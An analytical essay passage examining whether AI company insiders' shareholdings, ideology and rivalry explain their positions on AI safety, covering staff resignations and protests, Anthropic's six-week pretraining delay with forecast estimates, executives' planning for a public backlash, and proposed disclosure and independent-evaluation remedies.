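When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, its exit papers included a promise not to disparage the company, and departing staff who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. He refused so that he would stay free to criticise OpenAI, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The terms became public the following month, and after an outcry OpenAI dropped them and let former employees keep their shares.

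He lost nothing in the end, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused. Shares like these would protect his family if AI took over most work, which he expected to happen fairly soon. He therefore risked a private hedge so that he could argue for collective safety, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Jacob Coxon gave up equity to leave Anthropic in September 2026, then campaigned for restrictions. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. Nolan reports that the protesters wanted a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful AI without human involvement.

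People like these attract attention because they are rare. Most of their colleagues stay, and it is hard to tell whether they want the shares, are not worried, or believe they can do more good inside the company. Amodei is reportedly concerned that new recruits are joining for the money (Landymore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*). If he is right, the staff who replace people like Coxon will tend to care more about the share price.

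Employees who stay can still ask for restraint. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Senior employees usually own more shares, so if wealth made people complacent about AI, we would expect them to be less concerned.

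Marks was describing concern, though, and a hedge could make someone less willing to act on their concern without reducing it. He added that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Coxon made a similar observation, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that many executives choose their words carefully in the press but express fear privately.

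Some of the best-protected staff are also the most outspoken. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that a small group of elite researchers, some of them among the world's highest-paid scientists, have challenged executives and complicated the companies' negotiations with Washington. We would expect this from Hirschman's argument about exit and voice, since people who have enough money to leave risk less by complaining. Being hard to replace probably helps these researchers as much as being rich.

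For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside both companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

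Many of these employees presumably own shares that would fall in value if their companies stopped training, so their doubts count against a simple version of the theory. But they spoke anonymously, which is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. Not all of the restraint they discussed would hurt shareholders, either. One proposal is to keep the best models inside the companies and sell only products based on them. The labs' owners would then have a powerful technology that nobody else could use, which might be very profitable.

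### What the six-week delay cost and achieved

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

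Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the delay cost. If it lowered a $1 trillion company's value by 1%, a founder with about 1.4% of the shares (240 million) would lose roughly $140 million. That would be a real sacrifice, but the founder would hardly notice it in daily life.

The delay probably gave the public very little extra time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. Using its model, the group estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Research continued during the delay, so the training run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November.

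The same group modelled a different kind of restraint, which is to wait before using a new model to help develop the next one:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei suggests as a law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

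Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. The estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and the forecasters want a pause in AI research and an international agreement, so they had reasons to find six weeks inadequate. Gaining time was also only one purpose of the delay. Better security could prevent theft of the model, a benefit that a forecast of dates leaves out.

Anthropic may not have been obliged to wait. In its 2023 safety policy, it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. According to Huxiu, it softened that promise in early 2026 so that it had to slow down only when it was well ahead and competitors were unlikely to catch up soon. Amodei says leads in this race are short, so the new policy probably didn't require the delay. The episode shows that a company can weaken a general commitment and still make a particular sacrifice, but outsiders can't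 rely on it to make another.

Earlier pauses were also temporary. According to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some development in the summer over safety concerns, then resumed once they had new safeguards. OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

### Planning for a public revolt

In October 2026, Axios reported on preparations that sound more like a private hedge. According to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen if an AI catastrophe turned the public and politicians against them. They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders told Axios they expected a major event within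 six to twelve months.

Curi's account is about companies and doesn't mention anyone's refuge. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives believe regulation can't pass now, but they want to influence the laws politicians will turn to after a disaster. They assume Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI but would run into difficulties, including the economy's dependence on AI investment and the many powerful models anyone can already download.

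This planning mostly serves the companies. It could also help the public, because a Congress that understands AI may write better laws in an emergency. OpenAI described its exercises as general preparedness for events it doesn't regard as inevitable. The leaders would benefit personally through their shares and reputations. They had been anxious about public anger for months. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reported in March that several chief executives were nervous about a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election.

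Even so, the planning could affect a company's incentives the way a refuge affects its owner's. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sees a 20% chance of a disaster that would lead to a shutdown and cost it half its value. The expected loss is $100 billion, so a precaution that halves the chance of disaster is worth $50 billion to the company. If planning would limit the loss to a quarter of the company's value, the same precaution is worth only $25 billion. The company still has a strong reason to prevent the disaster, but it is half as strong as before, while the people who would lose power and water face the same risk.

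### Which explanation fits best

Private protection from catastrophe is the weakest explanation for insiders' views on safety measures. Altman's position changed without any change in his supplies, Zuckerberg dismissed the danger years before anyone reported his shelter, and Thiel says he fears something his refuge wouldn't protect him from. Private protection could still reduce support for safety measures among people whose refuges and views are both unknown to the public.

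Financial interest explains more than private hedges do, including why investors in AI companies paid for a campaign against strict rules. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI's employees funded the other side, or why Kokotajlo risked most of his savings.

AI leaders' ideology is hard to separate from their financial interests. Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down would cause deaths that the technology could have prevented, and his firm invests in AI companies that benefit from light regulation. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the main disagreement among AI leaders as whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI widely or from containing it. Each position tends to suit the business of the person who holds it, but this doesn't show whether the belief or the business interest came first.

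Sceptics would add that the warnings are a business strategy. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that executives talk about future extinction to distract from present harms. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) notes that both companies renewed their calls for restraint while preparing to sell shares. This may explain some of the speeches, but it doesn't easily explain a six-week delay or a warning like Evan Hubinger's, which could complicate Anthropic's share sale, according to The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*.

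Rivalry and each company's belief that it is the safer one probably best explain how the labs themselves behave. Amodei makes this case openly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

He argues that a careful company can pull the whole industry towards better practices, and that it has more influence when it is in the lead. He considers stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

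Suppose a company's leaders think the first superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they build it and a 20% chance if a rival does, and that they have an even chance of being first. The overall risk is 15%. If they pause alone and their chance of being first drops to one in five, the risk rises to 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%. If a rule slows every company and halves both risks, the overall risk falls to 7.5%. These leaders would refuse to pause alone but would support a rule that binds everyone, even if they owned no shares and no refuge.

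The labs have roughly followed this pattern, supporting joint limits more readily than limits on themselves alone. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to create a coordinated way to slow risky jumps in capability. The Star reports that Anthropic's revised guidelines separate what the company will refuse to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't commit to avoiding alone. The six-week delay is an exception because Anthropic acted alone, but it was too short to give up much of a lead. Someone whose private protection had made them indifferent to catastrophe would have no reason to want a slowdown, even one that bound every lab.

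Insiders may sincerely believe that their company is safer than its rival, but if people at both companies believe this, at least one group is wrong. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Believing that their own company is safer is also convenient for insiders, because it implies that the work making them rich is good for the world. A large stake may therefore cause harm by making its owner too ready to trust their own company, which would be very hard to detect from the outside.

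### Proposed remedies

Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure rules for political money, so that voters can see who is paying for campaigns about AI. It also wants regulators to make sure that outside groups are independent of candidates, and it ultimately wants to end unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires. These changes would limit the extra influence of rich stakeholders, but they wouldn't require founders to disclose their refuges or shareholdings.

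Other proposals would take some safety decisions away from people with a stake in the outcome. Amodei wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Lifland supports all three. Amodei would also let the government block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects bitter disputes over such decisions because the science of measuring AI risk is immature, but prefers those disputes to trusting companies to judge the dangers of their own work.
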